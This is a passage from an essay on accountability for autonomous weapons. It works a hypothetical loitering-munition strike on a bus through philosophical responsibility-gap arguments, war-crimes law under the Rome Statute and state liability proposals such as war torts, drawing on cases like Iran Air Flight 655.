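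Suppose a commander sends a munition to search part of a town for radars, and it hits a bus. If the bus had taken another street, the munition might have hit nothing, so by this definition the commander did not control whether it hit that bus. But the commander did control whether a weapon that might hit a bus was in the air. Himmelreich compares this to a killer who starts a machine that kills one of two captives at random. The killer doesn't control which captive dies but is plainly responsible for the death.

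Unlike most commanders, the killer also has evil intentions. Himmelreich therefore adds the case of a mountain-rescue leader who sends rangers on a dangerous mission to save an injured climber. The climber and one ranger die. The leader may have done nothing wrong, but still has to explain why the risk was worth taking.

This is a good but limited answer to Sparrow. The outcome the commander controls includes every possible result of the mission, even the munition hitting nothing, so controlling it amounts to controlling the launch. That makes the commander answerable for the launch, but it does not show that the commander deserves blame for the deaths. Himmelreich says blame depends on further facts, such as what evidence the commander had, and leaves open how improbable a result can be and still count as part of the risk.

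Oimann (2023), in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, doubts that commanders will know enough about how a learning weapon will behave, because its behaviour depends on its software, its surroundings and the enemy. It would be hard to establish what a particular commander ought to have foreseen, so an army might blame officers simply for their rank. Himmelreich replies that anyone can foresee that a weapon will sometimes make mistakes, and that armed forces will test weapons and tell commanders how often they fail.

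The reply works only if commanders get that information. If tests show that a munition mistakes one bus in fifty for a radar truck in heavy rain, a commander who knows this and launches it over a rainy town has accepted the risk. If officials kept the figure from the commander, the blame shifts to them. If nobody tested the latest software, whoever allowed its use has to explain that decision.

### Soldiers are unpredictable too

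Armies already hold superiors responsible for soldiers whose actions they cannot fully predict. Himmelreich quotes a US Army regulation under which commanders are responsible for "everything their command does or fails to do". If a commander can be responsible for what a nervous young soldier does, it seems odd to exempt the commander from responsibility for what a drone does.

When a soldier shoots a prisoner, both the soldier and the commander can be responsible, but when a drone does it, there is nobody below the commander to blame. Oimann adds that officers train their own soldiers, whereas other people largely determine a weapon's behaviour long before the commander receives it. Working dogs may be a closer comparison, since nobody thinks a police dog can be guilty of a crime. Oimann cites Sebastian Köhler's argument that a handler who fails to take precautions is responsible for a bite,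 while a bite that occurs despite every precaution is an accident.

*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from the US Defense Department institute DKI APCSS, argues that an audit trail would help to hold a commander to account. People under stress have always made decisions that outsiders find hard to reconstruct, while software can record what information it considered and which options it rejected. Such a record does help when somebody did something wrong and would otherwise have escaped notice. But Oimann objects that tracing causes does not settle who deserves blame. A perfect engagement record of the attack on the bus might show only that everyone behaved reasonably.

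### Sharing responsibility

Looking for a single culprit may be a mistake. The philosopher Sven Nyholm, whose view Oimann describes, regards a military robot as a junior partner that works under human supervision. Similarly, a parent who asks a child to garden and watches over the work has a large share of responsibility for the result. On this view, the people who start, supervise and can stop a weapon's mission are responsible for what they and the weapon do together.

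Involving more people does not reduce each person's responsibility. If two officers ignore the same warning, each is as much to blame as one would have been alone. An organisation can also be responsible when no single member is. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and Oimann distinguishes it from the responsibility gap because there is still a group to hold responsible.

Oimann's main objection is that these solutions often confuse different responsibilities. An engineer may be responsible for a badly designed sensor, but that does not establish who is responsible for using the weapon near a school. The objection is fair, though less damaging if the inquiry covers the whole ministry, because a ministry that bought the weapon, set its acceptable error rate and sent it to war can answer for both design and use. Whether this satisfies Sparrow depends on whether the "someone" in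 his opening premise can be an institution, which could give relatives an explanation but could not be imprisoned.

### Blame, answerability and repair

"Responsibility" covers at least three things. A person deserves *blame* for doing something wrong without a good excuse. A person is *answerable* if others are entitled to demand an explanation of a decision, even if the decision was reasonable. *Repair* is the duty to make up for the harm, for instance by paying for medical care. The table shows one reasonable way to assign all three after the attack on the bus.

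| What the inquiry finds | Blame | Answerability | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commander ignored a known bus route | The commander | The commander and the ministry | The state |
| Officials hid a fault from the commander | Those officials | Those officials and the ministry | The state |
| Everyone took proper care and a rare error occurred | Nobody | The commander for the launch, the ministry for the accepted error rate | The state |

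Only the last finding leaves a responsibility gap, and only for blame. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, likewise separates blame from what he calls moral liability, the duty to compensate a victim, and doubts that making blameless people pay would always be unjust. Whether a court can convict anyone and what the law requires a state to pay are separate questions.

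Some philosophers would fill the gap by having a person volunteer to be held responsible. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (2015), propose that someone of sufficiently high standing accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* examines whether a person could take responsibility simply by declaring it. A minister who did so would have a strong reason to demand good tests of the weapon. But a promise to accept blame does not make the minister guilty, and a superior might order a junior officer to make one.

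Oimann objects that such arrangements, like compensation, do not satisfy the victims' resentment. She draws on John Danaher's idea of a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone but no suitable person exists. Königs replies that it would be odd to wish for more guilt just so that people had someone to punish. That seems right, but victims may also suspect that a guilty person is using the machine to avoid blame, and a ministry can answer that suspicion only with evidence.

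### Whether some gaps are tolerable

Tigard (2020) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that no such gap exists, because moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. Oimann and Tollon trace much of the disagreement to the older philosophical question of whether people are responsible independently of our practices of holding them responsible. If responsibility depends on those practices, as Tigard's view suggests, we can revise them when new machines arrive, but if it doesn't, revising them might only lead us to blame innocent people.

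Königs thinks gaps are possible but less troubling than Sparrow suggests. He mainly argues that a machine's autonomy never excuses human carelessness or malice. An engineer who releases an unpredictable vehicle without trying to reduce the danger is to blame if it injures someone. A gap can therefore arise only when everyone has taken proper care, so it gives nobody a reason to be careless. Königs admits that it is hard to say how much care a new technology requires.

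He also denies that gaps make a war unjust. Whether an attack respects distinction and proportionality depends on what the attackers do, and they can comply even if nobody would have been to blame for a failure. He thinks saving a single life matters more than expressing respect, and that a government could honour the dead in other ways, such as with monuments. But Sparrow's point was that the relatives are owed an explanation, and a monument is a poor substitute for one. The duty to answer meets that demand better, and it applies even when nobody is to blame.

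Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, argues that Königs's position is contradictory because a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. The dispute is mostly about words, because Königs defines a gap simply as an absence of blame caused by a machine's autonomy, and such an absence could be harmless.

Champagne's stronger argument is that the makers of a truly autonomous machine cannot determine what it does, however careful they are, so it makes no sense to say that their carelessness caused the harm. He compares such a machine to the revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are cartoon cowboys that can fly wherever they like, and asks whether we would give one to the police. We would not, but this counts against his conclusion, because if a police chief issued these revolvers and a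 bullet killed a bystander, we would blame the chief for issuing them. Champagne himself suggests demanding answers from the people who release such machines.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whom Oimann also discusses, compare weapons to bridges. Engineers build a bridge to withstand agreed conditions, and if a once-in-a-century storm destroys it, perhaps nobody is responsible for the deaths. A weapon could similarly have an agreed tolerance for error. But people who cross a bridge benefit from it, whereas civilians in an enemy town gain nothing from the weapon and had no say in the tolerance. Whoever sets that tolerance should have to defend it publicly.

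Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), arguing that some choices are tragic because every option does serious wrong, and that handing them to a machine can spare people part of the burden. This argument has some appeal for a hospital that must ration treatment. But in war, the burden of deciding to kill may help restrain people, so lightening it would be risky.

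### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on someone who hardly deserves it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied well-known accidents with automated systems and the press coverage that followed. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to a complex automated system may absorb the moral and legal blame for an accident, protecting the technology's reputation as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver.

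An Observer column, also called *Moral crumple zones*, applies the term to the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France aircraft and the safety driver of an Uber test car. The Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software had failed to identify her correctly, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had reportedly been watching a television programme on her phone, but a person who is partly at fault can still take blame that belongs to others.

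Rules on human control could easily produce the same result with weapons. An operator who has two minutes to approve forty vehicles as targets is easy to blame, because the engagement record contains the operator's name, identity code and decision. The people who set the pace and chose the software may not appear in that record. An inquiry should therefore ask what each person knew, how much time they had and whether they had the authority to refuse. If the operator could not realistically have refused, the inquiry should investigate whoever designed the procedure.

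A single strike can involve both problems. A ministry might blame the operator in public while its senior officials say nobody could have predicted the software's behaviour.

### When control is real

If a commander has good test results for an autonomous weapon, sets tight limits on target, area and time, and can stop the weapon, then the claim that no one is responsible fails. The commander is answerable for the launch and deserves blame for any carelessness. Occasional errors that nobody could reasonably have prevented will remain, but these also happen with artillery and human soldiers, so they are a weak reason to ban autonomous weapons in particular.

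If control is missing, Sparrow may be right that armed forces should not use the weapon, because launching a weapon whose choices nobody can foresee or limit would be reckless. But his premise that nobody is responsible fails, because whoever knowingly launched the weapon or ordered its use is responsible. Control can also be missing less obviously, when a large organisation divides the work so finely that nobody understands the risk. Perhaps no individual then deserves much blame, but the organisation must still answer for dividing the work that way.

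Not knowing who is responsible is a different problem from nobody being responsible. Königs insists on this distinction, and *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the usual concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". In war, a lack of evidence about who is responsible may be a more common problem than nobody being responsible.

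One moral objection could apply even with perfect control and complete records. Sparrow (2016) argues in *Robots and respect* that killing people with autonomous weapons fails to show them the respect owed even to enemies. Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves reply in *Robots and Respect* (2016) that there is no real difference from weapons that armies already accept. A soldier killed by a long-range missile, for instance, is also killed without being seen face to face. Sparrow's objection is strongest against weapons that target people and has little force against a gun that shoots down missiles. Those who accept it have a reason to prohibit anti-personnel autonomous weapons, however much accountability improves.

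## When a soldier or commander can be convicted

To convict someone of a crime, a prosecutor must show that this particular person did something the law defines as a crime, in the state of mind that the definition requires. A person can deserve blame without meeting that test. States defined the main war crimes with deliberate attacks on civilians in mind, so a strike that hits civilians by mistake is rarely a war crime, whether a person or a machine made the mistake.

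### A strike on a bus

Suppose a captain, whose superior is a colonel, has orders to destroy an enemy air-defence radar. The captain approves a loitering munition to search a square two kilometres wide at the edge of a town for thirty minutes and attack any radar truck it finds. In a five-minute briefing beforehand, a technician explained that the munition mistook one bus in fifty for a radar truck in trials. A sergeant launches the munition and watches its video on a screen with a stop command. Twenty minutes later, it hits a bus and kills twelve passengers.

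A bus line crosses the area, and about four buses pass in half an hour. If the munition has a 2% chance of mistaking each one, its chance of mistaking at least one is 1 − 0.98^4, or about 8%. This assumes that conditions in the town resemble those in the trials and that the munition doesn't find the radar first. The captain could have calculated this, but probably remembered only "one in fifty".

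Marta Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, reports that it is unclear whether an attack that results from a software failure counts as the act of the person who used the weapon. If a court accepts that it does, the case then depends on what the captain and the sergeant intended and knew.

### Intent and knowledge

The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians. Under Article 30, a person can normally be convicted only if they acted with "intent and knowledge". They intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

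ICC judges interpreted this strictly in 2014, in the trial of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Accountability* (McDougall, 2019), they held that such awareness means virtual certainty. For the crime of attacking civilians, they required proof that the accused meant to direct an attack, meant civilians to be its target and knew that they were civilians. The accused must also have known the facts that made the situation an armed conflict.

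The captain meant to attack a radar and took an 8% risk of hitting a bus, which is far below virtual certainty. At 2% per bus, the chance of a mistake would reach 95% only after 149 buses had passed. The ICC would therefore almost certainly acquit the captain. The statute also allows a defence of mistake of fact if the mistake means the accused lacked the required intent or knowledge.

If a general approves a hundred such missions, the munitions will probably hit about eight buses and will almost certainly hit at least one. Generals who order a long artillery campaign also know that some shells will go astray. Foreseeing that some attack will go wrong isn't the same as making civilians the object of an attack, so a court would probably not convict the general on the total alone.

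Other charges don't help the prosecutor much. The statute covers attacks that cause excessive civilian harm, but the harm must be "clearly excessive" compared with the overall military advantage, and the accused must have known that it would occur. Failing to take precautions is not a war crime in itself. Bo (2022), in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that the statute has no separate crime of failing to distinguish between military and civilian targets, although this is the breach that autonomous weapons are most likely to cause. Judges have sometimes treated such indiscriminate attacks as attacks on civilians, but that charge fits poorly because an indiscriminate attacker fails to aim properly rather than aiming at civilians.

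### "Wilfully" and recklessness

Additional Protocol I uses a different word, "wilfully". Under Article 85, wilfully making civilians the object of attack is a war crime if it causes death or serious injury. The protocol has no court of its own, so it relies mainly on national courts to try offenders. According to a 2022 study by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, which Bo co-wrote, the ICRC's commentary on the protocol interprets "wilfully" to include recklessness but not ordinary negligence. Judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took the same view, though some scholars still dispute it.

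Recklessness means foreseeing a risk and taking it without good reason. Many continental legal systems instead use *dolus eventualis*, which usually also requires the person to accept the bad result or be indifferent to it. A captain who thinks "a bus may come, and if it does, too bad" has both states of mind, but one who sees the same risk and sincerely trusts that no bus will come may be reckless without *dolus eventualis*.

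Article 30 of the Rome Statute does not mention recklessness or *dolus eventualis*. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) reads the Katanga judgment as excluding both, and McDougall agrees. SIPRI considers *dolus eventualis* still an open question, partly because the crime of attacking civilians is defined with the word "intentionally", which might not mean quite the same as intent under Article 30. After Katanga, though, a captain on trial at the International Criminal Court would have the better argument that neither is enough to convict.

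Bo would like the law to reach people who knowingly accept the risk of killing civilians in an AI-assisted attack, a mental state called *dolus eventualis*. But in *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), Bo concludes that even this standard would not allow a conviction in most cases where people and machines work together, because the machine changes the conditions in which people think. If a sergeant's screen labels a bus "radar" and the sergeant trusts the label, the sergeant may never consider that the vehicle could be a bus. Recklessness requires awareness of the risk, so automation bias can protect an operator from conviction.

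The captain knew of the risk but might have had a good reason to take it. Accepting an 8% chance of hitting a bus may look reasonable if the radar was guiding missiles at rescue helicopters, but much less so if the captain could have waited an hour for the road to clear. Another drawback of a recklessness standard is that an officer who skipped the briefing would be harder to convict than one who listened.

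### Failing to press stop

Suppose the sergeant recognised the bus ten seconds before impact and did nothing. Bo's 2022 article discusses almost the same case, in which a weapon set to attack a tank heads for a bus full of civilians. Convicting the sergeant would be difficult because the treaties define these crimes as "launching" or "directing" an attack, and the sergeant only failed to stop one.

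Most national legal systems treat a failure to act like an act if the person had a legal duty to prevent the harm. Article 86 of Additional Protocol I requires states to punish grave breaches that result from such failures. The drafters of the Rome Statute rejected a general provision on omissions, and scholars disagree about what this rejection implies. The sergeant probably had such a duty, because IHL requires those who carry out an attack to suspend it when it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. A defence lawyer could argue that the sergeant was only watching a screen and so was not carrying out the attack.

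A conviction also requires that the sergeant could have stopped the munition. A frozen screen, a jammed link or a warning one second before impact would each rule it out. Bo expects prosecutions to focus more on failures to supervise, since soldiers increasingly oversee weapons rather than fire them.

### Which versions end in conviction

| What happened | Likely outcome | Evidence the court needs |
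|---|---|---|
| The captain set the munition to attack buses | Conviction, at the ICC or in a national court | Mission settings and proof of who entered them |
| The captain knew that a new fault made it attack nearly every large vehicle, and that buses were running | Conviction possible, even at the ICC | The fault report, proof that the captain read it, traffic information |
| The captain knew the error rate and the bus route, and had no pressing reason to attack | Probably none at the ICC; possible where "wilfully" includes recklessness | Briefing notes, the order, the alternatives available |
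| The captain never asked about buses | No war crime; perhaps a military offence | Orders or manuals that required the check |
| The sergeant recognised the bus and chose to let the munition hit it | Possible, if the court accepts that an omission can be an attack | The video, the state of the link, the time available |
| Officials told the captain that the munition never mistook buses | None for the captain | Test reports and the officials' messages |
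| Everyone took proper care and a rare error occurred | None | Records that clear those involved |

McDougall considers a case close to that of the known fault, in which a programming error makes a weapon attack indiscriminately and somebody keeps using it after this becomes apparent. That person probably has the state of mind that the crime requires. But a fault can be apparent and still be too infrequent to make a strike on a bus virtually certain. A fault that affects nine buses in ten could make it so, but one that affects one in ten could not unless a great many buses were passing.

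Much of this evidence dates from before the launch, so engagement records alone won't supply it, but legal reviews can help. SIPRI explains that a reviewer's conditions may end up in the weapon's manual, and that departing from the manual gives prosecutors evidence of intent or knowledge. If the manual forbids use in towns, the captain has to explain the launch. If the manual allows it, the captain can generally assume that the testers and reviewers did their jobs in good faith.

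### Why command responsibility fits badly

Prosecutors often use a different doctrine against senior officers whose part in a crime is hard to prove. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is guilty of crimes by forces under the commander's effective control if three further conditions hold:

1. The commander knew about the crimes or, in the circumstances, should have known.
2. The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress them, or to report them for prosecution.
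3. The crimes resulted from the commander's failure to control those forces properly.

Some lawyers have proposed treating the munition as the captain's subordinate, so that the captain could be convicted under a "should have known" standard, which is much lower than virtual certainty. A captain who should have expected the mistake would then be guilty even without intending or foreseeing it. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) rejects this idea.

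Effective control means the practical ability to prevent or punish crimes. ICC judges look for signs such as the power to give orders, promote and discipline people, or withdraw forces from the fighting. Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias, whom Spadaro criticises, point out that a commander can also withdraw or replace an autonomous weapon and limit where it operates. But commanders can do this with any weapon, including a rifle, so it doesn't make an autonomous weapon a subordinate. The doctrine also includes a duty to discipline subordinates who commit crimes or hand them over to prosecutors, which a commander cannot do with a weapon.

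Command responsibility also requires a crime by the subordinate. Buchan and Tsagourias think it is enough for the machine to perform the forbidden act, drawing on the view that a superior can be guilty even when the subordinate has an excuse, such as mental illness. Spadaro replies that excuses are exceptional, whereas a machine can never have the intent that makes an attack on civilians a crime. This seems right, because otherwise any malfunction could make the officer in charge guilty of a war crime on a standard close to negligence.

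Article 28 still applies between people. If the captain deliberately attacked the bus and the colonel knew of the plan and did nothing, the colonel is guilty too. The same is true if the colonel failed to act on a report of the crime afterwards. But if the captain made an honest mistake, there is no crime for the colonel to be responsible for, however badly the colonel supervised the unit.

Spadaro argues that a first accident puts both the operator and the superior on notice, and that the superior may then have to order the system out of service until engineers have corrected it. That is sound advice, but notice alone won't produce many convictions. One strike on a bus hardly changes an estimate that the munition makes a mistake one time in fifty, and the next operator could still be convicted only if they had the state of mind that the crime requires. A conviction is more likely if investigators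 find that the latest software misidentifies almost every bus and the colonel keeps using the munitions.

### The reply that accidents have never been crimes

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller sees nothing new in this. According to Bo's 2025 article, Heller compares such strikes with those of a soldier who attacks a vehicle, genuinely believing it is an enemy tank, or who fires a normally reliable missile that malfunctions. The soldier is not a criminal in either case. Heller would worry about a gap in accountability only if autonomous weapons made it larger than it already is with human soldiers, and he expects the weapons to misidentify fewer targets. McDougall adds that if armed forces had to give up every means of fighting that can kill civilians without anyone being guilty, they would have to give up human soldiers too. DKI APCSS similarly sees AI as continuing a long trend, from artillery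 to guided missiles, of distancing those who use force from its consequences.

Bo replies that the existing gap is no reason to be content. Armies divide targeting among so many people that each can blame somebody else's information, and the word "mistake" may conceal recurring failures. Bo also doubts that anyone can compare human and machine errors properly, because armed forces publish little about the human error rate and many errors have both human and machine causes. For example, a hurried operator who approves a machine's wrong label may have had no realistic chance of noticing the error.

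Heller is right about the attack in which everyone took proper care, because convicting the captain would mean punishing someone for bad luck. But a fault in a recognition program can recur in every munition that carries it, whereas a soldier who confuses a bus with a tank does so once. Software can also make guilt easier to prove, because an army may have measured the program's error rate and recorded who received that figure. It rarely has such evidence for a tired soldier.

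### A recklessness standard

States that want to convict the captain who took a needless risk could make recklessness sufficient for the crime of attacking civilians. National legislators can do this for their own courts. At the ICC, the judges would have to depart from Katanga, or the member states would have to amend the definition of the crime. Such an amendment would bind only the members that accept it.

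The change would make the law fairer, since knowingly risking the lives of a busload of people is a serious wrong even if the person taking the risk hopes no one will be hurt. It would not cover the sergeant who trusted the label or the captain who never thought about buses. Judges would also have to decide when a risk was justified, and they might treat a captain more harshly if people were hurt than if the same risk happened to harm no one.

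### A duty to know the weapon's limits

IHL has no explicit rule on how much users must know about a weapon's technology. SIPRI records disagreement about whether users of autonomous weapons should understand how the system works internally or only what effects to expect in a particular attack. Knowing the effects seems enough for the captain, who needs the error rate for buses in that day's weather but not the structure of a neural network. Spadaro finds a duty to have such knowledge implicit in the obligation to take constant care to spare civilians.

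Criminal liability for negligence would remove the advantage of staying ignorant of a weapon's risks. Neha Jain, whose proposal McDougall discusses, would punish a commander who authorises a weapon when they should have been aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and missing it was a gross departure from reasonable care. Geoffrey Corn would charge the officials who buy and field the weapon for foreseeable failures in its review and testing. Peter Margulies would extend command responsibility to cover machines, and would require commanders to have technical expertise, monitor the weapon in real time and review its results often.

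Under Jain's and Corn's proposals, nobody can be convicted when everyone has made all the proper checks and the weapon still kills civilians unlawfully. McDougall objects to this gap, but it is not a serious fault, because nobody in that case has done anything that deserves prison. Choosing the right defendant is harder. If the army allows five minutes for a briefing that needs an hour, the officer who set the schedule is a better defendant than the captain.

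### An offence of deploying without control

A separate offence could apply to the launch itself, whatever the munition hit. Hin-Yan Liu has proposed making it a crime to bring autonomous weapons into battle, by analogy with the ban on recruiting child soldiers. McDougall replies that this would indirectly prohibit the weapons, and that states should prohibit conduct before they criminalise it.

McDougall, who represented Australia in talks on adding war crimes to the Rome Statute, reports that most participating states wanted conduct to be clearly prohibited already before it was added as a crime. The statute's member states added the use of blinding lasers in 2017, but a proposal on anti-personnel mines had not succeeded by 2019.

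A narrower offence would avoid the first objection. It could punish anyone who knowingly activates an autonomous weapon without a time limit, a defined area or a working stop command, or who orders a subordinate to do so. The prosecutor could prove most of this from the weapon's settings and would not have to show what anyone thought about buses. Drink-driving laws work similarly, since police can charge a drunk driver who has hit nobody. An international version would need a binding rule on human control, which the CCW's members have not agreed on, but a state could add the offence to its own military code now.

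### National military law

Military codes already punish careless soldiers. SIPRI notes that some states treat certain negligent war crimes as offences, while others rely on disciplinary measures or ordinary criminal law. In the United States, a court martial can convict a soldier of dereliction of duty through neglect, without proof of intent to harm civilians. An enemy state that captured the captain would have fewer options, because lawful combatants are immune from prosecution for acts of war that comply with IHL.

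Outcomes in such cases have varied. In 2002 an American pilot mistakenly bombed Canadian troops in Afghanistan, killing four. The US Air Force first charged the pilot with involuntary manslaughter, but in the end imposed a reprimand and a fine of about $5,700 for dereliction of duty. After an American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz in 2015, killing 42 people, the military disciplined sixteen personnel but prosecuted nobody, explaining that those involved had not known the building was a hospital. After Iran's air defences shot down a Ukrainian airliner in 2020, an Iranian military court sentenced ten people to prison, though relatives of the dead accused the court of protecting senior officers.

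National military law is the quickest way to prosecute a captain who never asked about buses. But it also lets an armed force decide whether to investigate itself, and the families of twelve passengers may find a short sentence for neglect insulting. Some states let a lawyer outside the chain of command decide whether to prosecute, which reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it.

### Prosecutions up to late 2026

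Bo wrote in May 2025 that nobody had yet been prosecuted for war crimes involving autonomous weapons or AI-assisted targeting. No such prosecution appears to have become public since, nor does any criminal inquiry that depended on a targeting program's output. In November 2024 the ICC issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, partly over attacks on civilians in Gaza. The court's public summary of the warrants does not mention targeting software.

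The strike on the school in Minab could become the first test case, although the UN mission's finding is not a criminal charge. If senior commanders did bypass warnings to save time, as CNN's sources said, their conduct was closer to taking a known risk than to intending to hit civilians. That would probably not be enough for a conviction under Article 30. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the ICC, either. Dereliction of duty would be a more realistic charge, but the US military would decide whether to bring it.

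## What states owe when no one is to blame

Even if the captain is acquitted, the captain's state may have to compensate the families of the twelve bus passengers. State responsibility is separate from criminal guilt. It generally requires no guilty mind and leads to reparation instead of punishment, so it can arise even if nobody has committed a crime. But the state must have broken a rule, and the families need a body with the power to decide that it did.

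### State responsibility in three steps

The general rules are mostly customary law, which the UN's International Law Commission wrote down in 2001:

1. Attribution. The conduct must count as the state's own. A state answers for what its armed forces do, even if they exceed their orders.
2. Breach. The conduct must violate an obligation that binds the state.
3. Consequences. The state must stop the violation, promise not to repeat it if the circumstances call for that, and make full reparation.

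Autonomy hardly affects attribution. The sergeant who launched the munition belongs to the armed forces, so the launch was an act of the state. In *War Torts*, Rebecca Crootof (2016) argues that an autonomous weapon's actions are attributable to the state that fields it, whether lawyers compare the weapon to a rifle or to a soldier. Attribution is less certain if an armed group launched the munition or an enemy hacker took control of it.

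Reparation means restoring the earlier situation where possible and paying for the rest, and it may also include an apology. In the bus case, the state would owe money for medical care, funerals and lost income. The promise not to repeat the violation could matter even more to other people in the town, because it might oblige the army to withdraw the software that misidentifies buses as radar trucks.

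The difficulty is finding a breach. If the captain could have checked the bus timetable and didn't, the state has probably violated the duty of precaution and owes compensation, even though the captain is not a war criminal. But if everyone took proper care, there may be no violation, because the duty of precaution covers only what is feasible and proportionality depends on the harm the attacker could expect. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake about a target breaches the rule of distinction. If it doesn't, the families have no claim. *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians* (Donilon, Hathaway and Squires, 2026) concludes that in many cases states owe the innocent civilians they kill "nothing at all".

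Even a clear breach may never reach a judge, because the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, needs the consent of both sides. Crootof found that only 72 of the UN's 193 members had accepted the court's jurisdiction in general, and China, France, Russia and the United States were not among them. Families cannot sue there. Abraham's *Frameworks for Accountability* explains that under current law the claim belongs to their government, and families only benefit from it. A government may drop the claim to protect an alliance.

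The families usually can't sue a foreign state in their own courts either. In 2012 the ICJ ruled that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting victims of Nazi crimes sue Germany in Italian courts. The families can then sue only in the courts of the state that carried out the attack. The Dutch ruling on the bombed compound in Afghanistan shows that such a suit can succeed, but many states shield their combat operations from claims.

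### War torts

In national law, a tort is a civil wrong, such as careless driving, for which the injured person can claim compensation. Crootof proposes an equivalent for war, the "war tort", which she defines as a serious breach of IHL for which a state is responsible. The same attack can be both a war crime and a war tort, just as a punch can lead to both a prosecution and a civil suit.

Crootof wants strict liability for autonomous weapons, meaning a state pays for the injuries its weapon causes even if nobody was careless. The state could defend itself by proving that the victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk. One reason for strict liability is that victims could almost never prove carelessness, since large teams write the software and no single programmer knows all of it. Another is that it gives a state a reason to use a dangerous weapon less often, as well as more carefully.

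In the captain's mission, the munition had about an 8% chance of hitting a bus. If the state had to pay $250,000 for each of the twelve passengers after a hit, or $3 million in all, the expected cost of compensation would be $240,000 per mission. Under a rule that punished only carelessness, a state that took reasonable care would pay nothing, however many such missions it launched.

International law already has a strict rule for satellites. Under the 1972 Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects, a state that launches an object must pay for any damage it causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight, however careful the state was. If the object hits another state's satellite in space, the launching state pays only if it was at fault. The difference makes sense because people on the ground, like bus passengers under a loitering munition, have not chosen to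 take part in the activity that endangers them and can do little to protect themselves.

The convention's main test came in 1978, when a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars, and in 1981 the Soviet Union paid three million without admitting liability. The case was easier than most wartime claims would be. Nobody disputed whose satellite it was, the crash killed no one, and the two countries were not at war.

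Crootof's 2016 definition also leaves a gap because it still requires a serious violation, even though it doesn't require proof of carelessness. A state could argue that a genuine malfunction was not a violation. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022) closes the gap by making states pay for lawful acts that harm civilians, as well as unlawful ones. The table compares the results.

| What happened | Existing law | War torts, 2016 | War torts, 2022 |
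|---|---|---|---|
| The captain skipped a feasible check and the munition hit the bus | The state owes reparation | The state pays | The state pays |
| Everyone took proper care and the munition still hit the bus | Disputed, perhaps nothing | The state pays if the strike counts as a serious violation | The state pays |
| The munition hit the radar, and the blast lawfully killed a passer-by | Nothing | Nothing | The state pays |

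Abraham objects that the wider version treats war like peace. IHL permits some civilian deaths as a side effect of attacks on military targets, so he sees a contradiction in calling such a death a wrong that requires reparation. But a state can pay for a loss without implying that causing it was wrong, as governments routinely do when they lawfully take someone's land for a road. Abraham himself approves of Crootof's suggestion that states could run two schemes, one for wrongful attacks and an administrative one that pays regardless of fault.

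### Iran Air Flight 655

The best historical test of these ideas is the case of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an airliner over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing 290 people, including 66 children. Crootof writes that the ship's Aegis combat system had mislabelled the aircraft as an F-14 fighter, whereas Kahn and colleagues say that the system was right and the crew rejected its output. Under strict liability, the families would not have needed to establish which account was right, because the crew and the system both belonged to the US Navy.

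Within days, Washington offered to compensate the families. Iran took the case to the ICJ and demanded reparation and a ruling that the United States had broken the law. The United States contested the court's jurisdiction, but in 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million for the families of the 248 Iranian victims, at $300,000 for each wage-earner and $150,000 for each of the others. The United States never admitted fault, and the navy never publicly punished anyone.

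Some of the families had meanwhile sued in American courts. They accused the government of operating the ship negligently, and General Electric, RCA and other companies of designing Aegis badly. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected both claims. It found that judges could decide the case despite its political and military subject, and noted that claims for money are particularly manageable for courts. But people can sue the US government only where Congress has consented, and Congress had excluded claims arising from combat "during time of war". The judges held that the undeclared fighting in the Gulf counted as a time of war.

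The exclusion is so broad that, according to the Ninth Circuit (1992), it would have applied even if the crew had shot down the airliner deliberately. One of the court's reasons was that the threat of lawsuits makes people more cautious, and Congress did not want that caution from sailors in battle. Companies have no such immunity, but the court held that the same exclusion overrode the claims against the makers of Aegis. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1993.

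The families therefore received money without an admission of guilt, much as they would have under a war torts scheme. But the payment took eight years and depended on Iran's willingness to pursue the case. Iran could also try to base the ICJ's jurisdiction on treaties, including two on aviation and a 1955 friendship treaty with the United States. Washington has since ended the friendship treaty, and the aviation treaties would not help the families of children killed in a school in Minab.

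### Payment as a price for harm

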